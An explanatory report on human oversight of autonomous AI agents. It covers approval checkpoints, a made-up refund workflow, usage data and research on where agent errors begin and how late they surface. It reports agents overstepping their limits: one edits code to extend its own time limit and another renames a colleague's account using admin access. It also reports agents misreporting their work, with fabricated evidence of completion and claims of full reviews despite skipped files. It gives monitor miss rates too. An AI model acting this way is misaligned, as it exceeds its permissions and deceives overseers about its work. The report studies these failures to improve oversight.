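# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems and errors that go unnoticed until they do harm

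## Autonomous workflows and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what the system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define it similarly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In its best-known form, called "human in the loop", a person takes part in running the system, for instance by checking its outputs or making the final decision.

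Organisations now hand AI systems whole workflows, which are tasks made up of a chain of steps where later steps use the results of earlier ones. When the system runs the whole chain by itself, people may see only the request and the final result, and a mistake in an early step may surface only after, for example, a payment has gone out. Two organisations usually share responsibility for what people can see and do in between: the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work and normally employs the people who are supposed to supervise it.

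### From a goal to an action

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition but acknowledges that there is no agreed one.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets the user's goal and breaks it down into a plan, which the action layer executes with tools, memory and outside services. The model may revise the plan partway through in response to results from the tools, such as an error message, a missing file or an unexpected record. The agent produces both an output and a trace, which is the record of its actions.

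The user of such a system delegates both labour and what Passi and Singh call discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what someone asked for and what the agent did. Errors can enter when the agent turns the goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that the software company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments exceeded this limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it should have made the experiments run faster.

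Earlier kinds of AI gave people more opportunity to catch errors. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, overseeing a predictive system meant judging whether one output, such as a risk score, was correct. Chatbots made the job harder because a long text or a piece of code often has no single right answer to compare it with. In both cases, though, a person can read the output before using it, and a bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent acts on its own intermediate results and produces them faster than anyone can review them. Some of these results are also wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that call a real tool with the wrong parameters and agents that misreport what a tool returned.

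### An invented refund workflow

Suppose a retailer lets an agent handle its refund requests. The retailer is invented, and so are all its figures, which are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. For each request the agent goes through twelve steps:

1. Read the customer's message.
2. Identify the customer.
3. Find the order.
4. Establish what the customer paid.
5. Check the delivery record.
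6. Classify the reason for the request.
7. Look up the refund rule for that reason.
8. Decide whether the rule allows a refund.
9. Calculate the amount.
10. Select the account to pay.
11. Send the payment.
12. Tell the customer and close the case.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Refund requests per day | 2,000 |
| Requests that end in a wrong payment | 1%, or 20 a day |
| Cost of an ordinary wrong payment | €150 |
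| Cost of a large wrong payment | €1,500 |
| Time for a proper check of one request | 4 minutes |
| Reviewer's pay | €40 an hour |
| Requests one reviewer can check in a day | 90 |

Checking every request would take 2,000 ÷ 90, or about 22 reviewers. Each check costs €2.67 in pay, so the whole day's checking comes to about €5,333. If all twenty wrong payments are ordinary ones, they cost the retailer €3,000. Even reviewers who never missed anything would then cost more than they saved, and a manager who looks only at the money will cut the checks. The sum is sensitive, though. With two large payments among the twenty, the daily loss rises to €5,700 and full checking pays for itself again, just. (None of this counts the customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, who costs the retailer nothing that day.)

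This pressure also exists outside the example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their work week. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same research found that agents spend around 80% of session time waiting for human input. An organisation that sees its agents idle for that long has an obvious motive to ask people for less input.

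### Before, during and after the work

A retailer that won't pay for 22 reviewers has to decide what people will review and when. Passi and Singh distinguish steering before the agent starts, real-time monitoring while it works, and post-hoc auditing after it finishes.

Steering takes two forms, configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which files and services the agent can reach, how much computing time it may use, and which actions need approval. Guidance tells the agent how to work within those boundaries. For the refund agent, configuration might cap what it can pay out on its own, and guidance might tell it how to treat parcels that arrived late. The weakness of both is that somebody has to think of the problem in advance. Passi and Singh watched scientists in a computational biology laboratory argue over how much to specify beforehand while testing agents on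 routine analyses. With sparse instructions, the agent had to fill in the method itself and could misread the goal, while writing full instructions came close to doing the job for it. In a small experiment by the lab's lead researcher, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with full ones.

Monitoring includes reading the agent's actions as they appear, stopping a run, and answering at an approval checkpoint, where the workflow waits until a person approves, changes or rejects the next action. The agent's speed makes this difficult. Providers can easily build a scrolling log of tool calls, but the log is hard to use because the person has to work out which line matters while the agent carries on. Passi and Singh argue for showing a few cues that reveal a failure early enough to act on it. In their laboratory example, one task was to label when a fruit fly's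 leg is on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the plotted positions of the two legs did not, the lead researcher could tell at a glance that an earlier step had gone wrong.

The same case shows the limits of relying on a cue. One programming language used there counts from zero and another counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs on the plot still alternate, even though each label may belong to the wrong moment.

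Auditing comes last and, according to Passi and Singh, gets most of the attention from researchers and builders. An auditor has time that the person monitoring lacks, but the record can be very long. In one test they cite, the five cooperating agents that make up Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor shortcut, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

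Checking only the final result is quicker, but it can miss an error completely. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compute the average speed of each fly in a group and then average across the group. It used the speed of just one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The team discovered the substitution only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. Similarly, a refund agent that approved every request without checking the delivery record would pay the right amount on every valid claim, and an auditor who sampled a few of those claims would find nothing wrong.

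### What a supervisor needs

A person placed at one of these moments may still be unable to do anything useful. Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight.

- **Knowledge.** The supervisor understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. For refunds, that might mean knowing that the agent confuses exchanges with returns.
- **Observation.** The supervisor can see and interpret the intermediate steps, the assumptions and the information the agent retrieved, as well as the output. A screen that reads "refund approved, €150" falls short of this; the order and the delivery record have to be there too.
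- **Control.** The supervisor can direct the work, by restricting tools and data, requiring confirmation for certain actions or forbidding them.
- **Timely intervention.** The supervisor can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet the builders of the systems that Passi and Singh observed mostly provided ways to intervene, sometimes provided control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh explain this partly by effort, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

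The framework covers a wider range of situations than its evidence does. The case studies come from one laboratory, whose team ran prepared tasks and examined the results rather than watching agents continuously. Such studies can show that an agent may pass a check by a bad method, but not how often this happens in a refund department. The four conditions are better read as a list of things whose absence would explain a failure. They hold up well on that reading, because it is hard to describe an intervention that lacked one of them and succeeded other than by luck.

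### How much supervision agents get

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two datasets. The first covered use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on the company's models.

Long unattended runs were the exception in Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

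Users changed how they oversaw Claude Code as they gained experience. At that time, it required approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step, but watching and stepping in when something needs redirection.

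That seems plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people catch errors. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some came from users who already had what they needed. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

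The sample of customers' tool calls suggests that people supervise complex tasks less. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, or that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

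The last figure can understate the risk because it is a share of actions rather than runs. In the refund workflow, sending the payment is one of twelve steps, or about 8% of the agent's actions, but every run that ends in a refund includes it. Adding a hundred harmless look-ups before each payment would make the share of irreversible actions far lower without changing how much money is paid out.

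The figures also call for caution because all the data come from one provider, which sells the products in question. The researchers used Claude to make the classifications, and for privacy reasons they could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Where they could validate the classifications, Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so considering that error alone, 87% and 67% are upper bounds. The opposite error is also possible, since a customer's staff may review the work later, out of Anthropic's sight. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Software is easier to check than the fairness of a refund decision, because programmers can run code to see whether it works.

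Anthropic has since changed the arrangement the study measured. The old default led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Since 14 August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have by default used an automated check that blocks actions it classes as risky and allows the rest. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

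According to the August announcement, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, because a plan gives people more to object to. Still, it suggests that people who approve single commands with little scrutiny will engage with a question about the direction of the work.

Whether the automated check makes up for the lost approvals depends on what can go wrong. In Anthropic's own experiment, it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone ahead. The retailer has a further problem because the check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems,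 and the command that pays €150 on a bad claim is the same as the one that pays it on a good claim. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Inside Anthropic, the shift from people to automated screening has gone further. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Such a low block rate would be equally consistent with agents that seldom do anything wrong and with software that misses most of what they do wrong. To find out which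 is the case, someone would have to check a sample of the actions that the software let through.

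## Trace where errors enter a workflow and when they become visible

Suppose a customer named Anna Novak writes to the retailer that her new kettle arrived broken. The retailer has no record of her email address, so at step 2 of the refund workflow the agent searches by name. It finds a different Anna Novak and continues with that customer's file.

The agent makes no further mistake. It finds the other customer's latest order, a coat, and correctly reads that she paid €150 and that the parcel arrived four days ago. It classifies the reason as damage on arrival, finds the rule that allows a refund for damage reported within 14 days, and calculates €150. Then it sends the money to the account on file, emails a confirmation to the address on file and closes the case.

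The agent guessed at the match in step 2. From step 3 on, the workflow treated the match as correct, because later steps took their facts from the customer file, which looks the same whether the agent guessed or knew. At step 11 the error left the retailer's systems as a refund paid to the wrong person. It may not become visible until a week later, when the first Anna Novak asks where her money is. If the same agent reads her message, it may find a completed refund and tell her that the money is on its way. The agent had the evidence to catch the error by step 3, since the message was about a kettle and the order was for a coat, but no step in the workflow compares the two.

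*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run that followed a similar pattern. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and changed that account's name to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

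### Why multiplying step accuracies misleads

Analysts often estimate the risk in a long workflow by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If each of N steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole run is correct with probability $p^N$. For twelve steps at 99.9% each, that is $0.999^{12}$, or 98.8%. At 2,000 requests a day, about 24 runs would contain an error, close to the 20 wrong payments assumed for the retailer. At 99% per step, the probability that all twelve steps are correct falls to 88.6%, and for 69 steps it is slightly below 50%.

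The formula is a useful warning that a step that looks reliable by itself may not be reliable enough in a chain. But it applies only if one wrong step ruins the run, which is often false. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of agents on computer tasks and found that in 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems because it leaves out the runs that failed. About 433 of the 610 successful runs recovered from an error, while 1,184 runs failed, so only about 27% of all runs with an error recovered. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured the rate directly in 2,518 runs and got 30.5%. (Both teams used published runs from the same benchmark, so the agreement may partly reflect shared data.) *How Fast Do Agents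 Rot?* (2026), however, found that accuracy per step never recovered after an error.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on feedback. In the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues examined, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test revealed the mistake. In tasks that involved operating a computer, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The refund workflow has no equivalent of a failing test, so the 19% figure is probably the better guide.

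The formula also treats steps as independent, but errors cluster. In the same software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. At the software rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run if each step depended only on the one before. Twelve independent steps with that error rate would all be right in 55% of runs, compared with 68% when errors cluster this way. So fewer runs go wrong than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more errors each. A supervisor who finds one error in a run therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

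Some of this clustering may occur only because hard tasks produce many errors. But there is also experimental evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. As Wang and colleagues recount, this made the models less accurate in later steps.

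A better model allows for both errors and repairs. In one from Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error into a clean run, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of turning into irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that correcting errors can prevent many failures even if the agent makes new errors at the same rate.

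An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, reports completing a task that long without errors by splitting it into the smallest possible steps, checking for errors locally and taking a vote among several attempts at each step. The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Voting would therefore correct a chance error by the refund agent at step 2, but not a name search that returns the wrong Anna Novak every time.

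### When failed runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues studied when failures begin. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents type commands into a computer and automated tests check the final state. Each model ran inside three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people reviewed each failed run in full and decided the final labels.

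Three moments were marked in each of the 1,184 failed runs. The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined the failure, and it need not be the first mistake in the run. Lock-in is the point after which the run was not observed to recover, though nobody can tell whether recovery was impossible. The third moment is the first observable sign that something is wrong.

| Moment | Median step |
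|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First observable sign, in runs that had one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was only one step, so a supervisor typically has less time to step in than the five steps suggested by subtracting 7 from 12. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, leaving no chance to recover. Another 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A supervisor who checks in every five steps would therefore catch many of the slow failures but miss most of the quick ones.

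Errors can also enter later in a run. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) labelled 486 failed runs, 400 of them from a benchmark that includes customer service, and found that the critical error often came in the middle of the run or later. They attribute this to these agents gathering information first and making their important decisions afterwards. The refund workflow follows the same order, with steps 1 to 5 mostly collecting facts and steps 6 to 10 mostly making decisions. A retailer that put all its checks at the start because of the Terminal-Bench result could miss many errors.

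Qi and colleagues also counted every local mistake in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical mistakes, so the number of mistakes in a log is a poor measure of how badly a run went.

### Seventeen steps in the wrong folder

One of Zhao and colleagues' cases shows how an error can stay hidden for so long. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without an error message, and the agent made the decisive error when it took the lack of a message to mean success.

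By step 6 the agent had committed to the wrong folder, and the run had locked in. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote the website's pages there without any errors, because creating files works the same way in either folder. At step 23 it tried to record the finished work in Git and got an error because it was not in a repository. This error came 17 steps after lock-in and 21 steps after the mistake.

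One extra command to display the current folder would have exposed the problem at step 3. The agent had no obvious cue to run it, because a successful folder change normally produces no output either.

The error surfaced at the first step that could not work unless the assumption was true. This suggests asking, for each step in any workflow, which later step will fail if that one is wrong. If the agent has the wrong Anna Novak, no later step will fail, because every system it uses will accept her file, her order and her account.

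### What starts the errors, and how they end

Zhao and colleagues also classified what triggered each decisive error. The refund examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Share of failed runs | A refund equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% | Taking the first Anna Novak found to be the right one |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% | Not knowing that the payment system expects cents |
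| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% | Forgetting that sale items are not refundable |
| Choosing a sound method but failing to carry it out | 8.8% | Miscalculating a partial refund |
| Meeting an outside obstacle | 8.8% | Finding the order database offline |
| Misreading output | 4.4% | Taking a dispatch date for a delivery date |
| Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% | Carrying on after seeing that the order was for a coat |
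| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% | Paying before looking at the delivery record |

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, but misused it. In one run, the agent got an error because the program "sudo", which lets a user act as administrator, was not installed. It concluded instead that it lacked permission to create the folder it had been asked for, and built everything somewhere else. A more capable model would know more and so make fewer of the errors in the second row, but it might still act on an assumption that nothing forces it to test.

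Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after they had locked in. In another 24%, the agent saw that something was wrong but spent a median of 21 steps repairing the wrong thing. In 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. Such checks look like diligence in a log, so a supervisor should ask what each one could have revealed.

In 26% of failed runs, the agent used fake evidence to claim results or completion. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as a response to failure rather than a cause. An agent's claim of success is therefore least reliable when a run has failed, which is when a supervisor most needs accurate information.

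A run can also fail without a visible error even when the agent fabricates nothing. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. For example, an agent that sends money to the wrong Anna Novak can still truthfully report "€150 sent, case closed."

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Missing information only partly explains why runs fail. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents received some observable error signal in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. But they reacted to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

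Wang and colleagues found much the same in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, which worked mostly on research questions. They looked for the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result. In the 88 runs where they could measure its position, the origin came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

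In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

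In 29 runs, someone or something flagged a deviation, but no response fully removed the false belief or faulty data behind it. Typically the agent made a new plan and changed its next action but kept the false belief.

The two studies seem to disagree about fabrication. Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly follows failure, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it started the failure in 26% of their runs. This is at least partly because they define fabrication differently. Wang and colleagues include any fact, search result or verification that an agent asserted without having obtained it, and even placeholder text that an agent passed to a tool as if it were real data. A supervisor has to allow for both invented facts that enter early and false claims of success that appear late.

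These results need more caution than Zhao and colleagues' because Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang and colleagues don't report how often Claude agreed with human annotators using the same protocol. They did compare the error origins Claude identified with an earlier set of human labels, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs.

A text search of the original records, done without the AI annotator, showed that the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs by Magentic-One, the team of five agents mentioned earlier. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the one in charge in 21 of the 25, most often the one that browses the web. A deployer could face the same problem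 if, say, its software approved a refund whenever the agent failed to reply in time. The case file would contain a decision that looked like the agent's, but investigators would find no agent reasoning behind it.

### Why diagnosis blames too late a step

An investigator normally works backwards from the damage and can easily stop too soon. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) built an AI tool that searches failed programming runs for the earliest decisive error, which they defined as the first step whose correction would have turned failure into success. To test their human-made labels, they corrected the labelled step in 30 runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded.

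The tool found the exact step where the error occurred in 52% of 102 runs. When it was wrong, it chose a step that was too late 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. It did worst on early errors. Depending on the model behind the tool, it located 19% to 26% of the errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those around the middle.

Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an error in the middle of a run leaves a contrast between the good steps before it and the bad steps after it. An early error leaves no such contrast, because nearly every step builds on it. The error may also exist only in the plan and become visible when a later action carries it out. Or its effects may build up unnoticed until one step makes them obvious, and that step is blamed for the earlier error.

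Other systems share this weakness. Rahman and colleagues asked six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in long runs. None succeeded in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. People may also place errors too late. In 37 of 88 runs, the origin that Wang and colleagues identified came before the step that human annotators had called decisive. This comparison is weaker evidence because an origin and a decisive step are not quite the same thing.

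Blaming too late a step leads to the wrong repair. In the Novak case, the error would appear in the retailer's accounts at step 11, where the money went to the wrong person. The obvious remedy, checking that the account matches the customer file before paying, would not have caught the error because the account did match the file. To find the cause, an investigator has to trace the inputs of each suspicious step back until reaching a step that had good inputs and produced a bad result.

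In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually without a single turning point. Investigators who must always name one step as the cause will sometimes name one when no single step was responsible.

### Newer models and live systems

The runs in Zhao and colleagues' study date from May 2025 onwards, and the agents passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the combination of model and program. Newer agents fail much less often. In a set of Terminal-Bench runs that Rahman and colleagues used to test their own checking tool, a single attempt succeeded 82% of the time. It is less clear whether the newer agents' remaining failures begin as early or stay hidden as long.

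Two other papers from 2026 that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that hidden errors persist. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents pointed out the error in 91% of trials when a tool openly reported it, but in only 59% when the tool returned a believable but wrong value. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth and colleagues found that programming agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap.

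Benchmarks also differ from a refund department in ways that better models will not change. A Terminal-Bench task ends with a test of whether the agent succeeded, but a closed refund case may never be checked. Wang and colleagues studied agents working in sandboxes, so their data cannot show what happens after an error reaches a bank or a customer.

There is much less evidence from live systems. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, tracked silent failures in a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026 with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further automated checks, which mostly kept passing, but about 70% of the silent failures came to light only when a person looked at the output as a user would see it. This is one researcher's account of one system, so the percentage may not carry over to others. It does show that a system can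 have thousands of automated checks and still fail in ways that none of them was designed to detect.

### A table of possible errors for each step

A deployer can look for such gaps before anything goes wrong. For each step in the workflow, someone who knows the work writes down what could be wrong, what would reveal it, who would see that, and how soon. Since false premises were the largest cause in Zhao and colleagues' study, a good first question is which assumptions the step relies on. It also helps to check what the step returns when it fails, because it may return nothing.

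The entries should describe the workflow as it runs now. "An audit" is too vague for the second column, because an auditor needs to know what to look for. "Nobody" is a valid entry in the third column. The following table covers three steps of the refund workflow.

| Step | What could be wrong | What would reveal it | Who would see that | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Identify the customer | The file belongs to someone else with the same name | The message mentions a product that is not in the order | Nobody, because no step compares them | Possible at step 3; in practice about a week later, when the real customer writes again |
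| 5. Check the delivery record | The look-up returns nothing, and the agent takes this to mean that the parcel arrived | The customer complains that she has neither the parcel nor a refund | The customer; staff only if her complaint reaches a person | The same day for the customer; perhaps never for staff |
| 7. Look up the refund rule | The agent uses a rule that the retailer has since replaced | The agent's rule differs from the current policy | The finance team, at its monthly review | Up to 30 days |

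The last column gives the detection delay, which is the time, or the number of cases, between an error and when someone able to act on it notices. At step 5, the customer knows at once that the refusal is wrong, but this does not end the delay because she cannot reverse it. If the agent also answers complaints, it may consult the same empty record and refuse her again. The retailer could shorten the delay by making the look-up return "no record found" and sending those cases to a person.

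The easiest improvement at step 2 is to compare the product in the message with the product in the order. The agent has both by step 3, eight steps before the payment. This comparison won't help when a customer doesn't name the product, so the retailer would still need another way to confirm who she is.

Step 7 is different because its error is a systematic fault, one mistake that repeats across many cases. Suppose the outdated rule causes five of the day's twenty wrong payments. After 30 days it will have caused 150, at a total cost of €22,500 if each costs €150. If a reviewer needs four minutes a day to compare the agent's rules with the current policy, the comparison costs about €80 over the same period and limits the fault to roughly one day's cases.

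## Decide which steps must wait for a person

A table of possible errors shows a deployer where mistakes could go unnoticed. The retailer cannot assign a reviewer to every row, so it has to choose a few steps that need a person's approval and let the rest of the workflow run without it.

### Sorting the actions

The choice depends mostly on whether someone can reverse an action, how many people or records it touches, and how soon an error would show if nobody checked. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that classifies actions by reversibility and impact. Software blocks every action on a forbidden list, lets through every action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person, so an action nobody foresaw waits for approval.

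Being able to reverse an action helps little if the error is noticed too late. Even if the retailer's bank could recall a payment for one day, the retailer could not have reversed the refund to the wrong Anna Novak, because the error took a week to surface. Cancellation windows have the same weakness. For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user and allowing, for example, 30 seconds to cancel. That is long enough to stop an obviously unfinished email, but a notice reading "refund of €150 to Anna Novak" would not show that the money was going to the wrong person.

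It is easy to underestimate the effects of an action that changes how the system handles later ones. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows on which coding agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions. The closest equivalent for the retailer is an edit to the stored refund rules.

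| Action | Can someone reverse it? | What it touches | When an error would show | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to reverse | Nothing directly | At a later step, if at all | Proceed |
| Add a note to a customer's file | Yes | One record | When someone next reads the file | Proceed and log |
| Pay €150 | For one day | One customer | After about a week | Calculate |
| Pay €1,500 | For one day | One customer | After about a week | Calculate |
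| Refuse a refund | Yes, if the customer persists | One customer | Perhaps never, for staff | Calculate, but include the customer's loss |
| Change a refund rule | Yes, but not the payments already made | Every later case of that kind | After up to 30 days | Wait |

People who use agents also consider whether an action fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The refund agent may be allowed to pay refunds, but if a customer only asked when her parcel would arrive, a refund of any size should wait for a person.

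### When a check pays for itself

For the rows marked "calculate", checking beforehand pays when

$$p \times L \times c > k$$

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action goes through, c is the catch rate (the share of reviewed errors that the reviewer notices), and k is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

Each of the retailer's refunds has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a check costs €2.67. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong payments, a check saves more than it costs only for refunds above about €444, which is €2.67 divided by 0.01 × 0.6. Checking a €150 refund prevents an average loss of €0.90, about a third of what the check costs, while checking a €1,500 refund prevents an average loss of €9. Only large refunds should therefore wait for a person.

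Suppose again that two of the day's twenty wrong payments are large. If large refunds go wrong as often as ordinary ones, the retailer handles 200 large requests a day.

| | Large refunds | Ordinary refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 1,800 |
| Cost of checking them all | €533 | €4,800 |
| Loss from wrong payments without checks | €3,000 | €2,700 |
| Loss that reviewers prevent | €1,800 | €1,620 |

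Checking everything would cost €5,333 and prevent a loss of €3,420. Checking only the large refunds leaves the retailer €1,267 better off each day and takes two or three reviewers instead of 22.

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the retailer's reviewers caught errors at that rate, the threshold would be about €1,960, and even the large refunds would not be worth checking. The chance of error also differs between cases. If 10% of refunds go wrong when the name search finds several customers, the threshold for those cases is €44, so an ordinary €150 refund should wait for a person too, although a checkpoint based only on the amount would let it through.

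The natural place for the checkpoint is just before step 11, where the agent sends the payment. A reviewer there can catch mistakes from all ten earlier steps if the screen shows the customer's message and the order as well as the amount. In longer workflows, earlier checkpoints can keep the agent from working for hours on a false assumption. Users also seem to like them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming once at the end, though this preference is weak evidence of how many errors people catch.

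### What the calculation leaves out

Of the factors left out, delay is the easiest to add. A checkpoint delays 99 correct refunds for every wrong one, and if each wait costs the retailer €1 in follow-up messages, the threshold rises from €444 to €611. For agents that work for hours, waiting can cost far more than the reviewer's time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under automated checks than under the previous default. That figure measures how often the old prompts stopped the work, but not how much harm they prevented.

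Delay also tempts people to remove the checkpoint. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, avoided its approval prompts. Some gave the agent full access, and others wrote rules that let through any command beginning with "python", though such commands can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved actions that users had let through automatically, and 31 involved prompts that did not make a command's effect clear.

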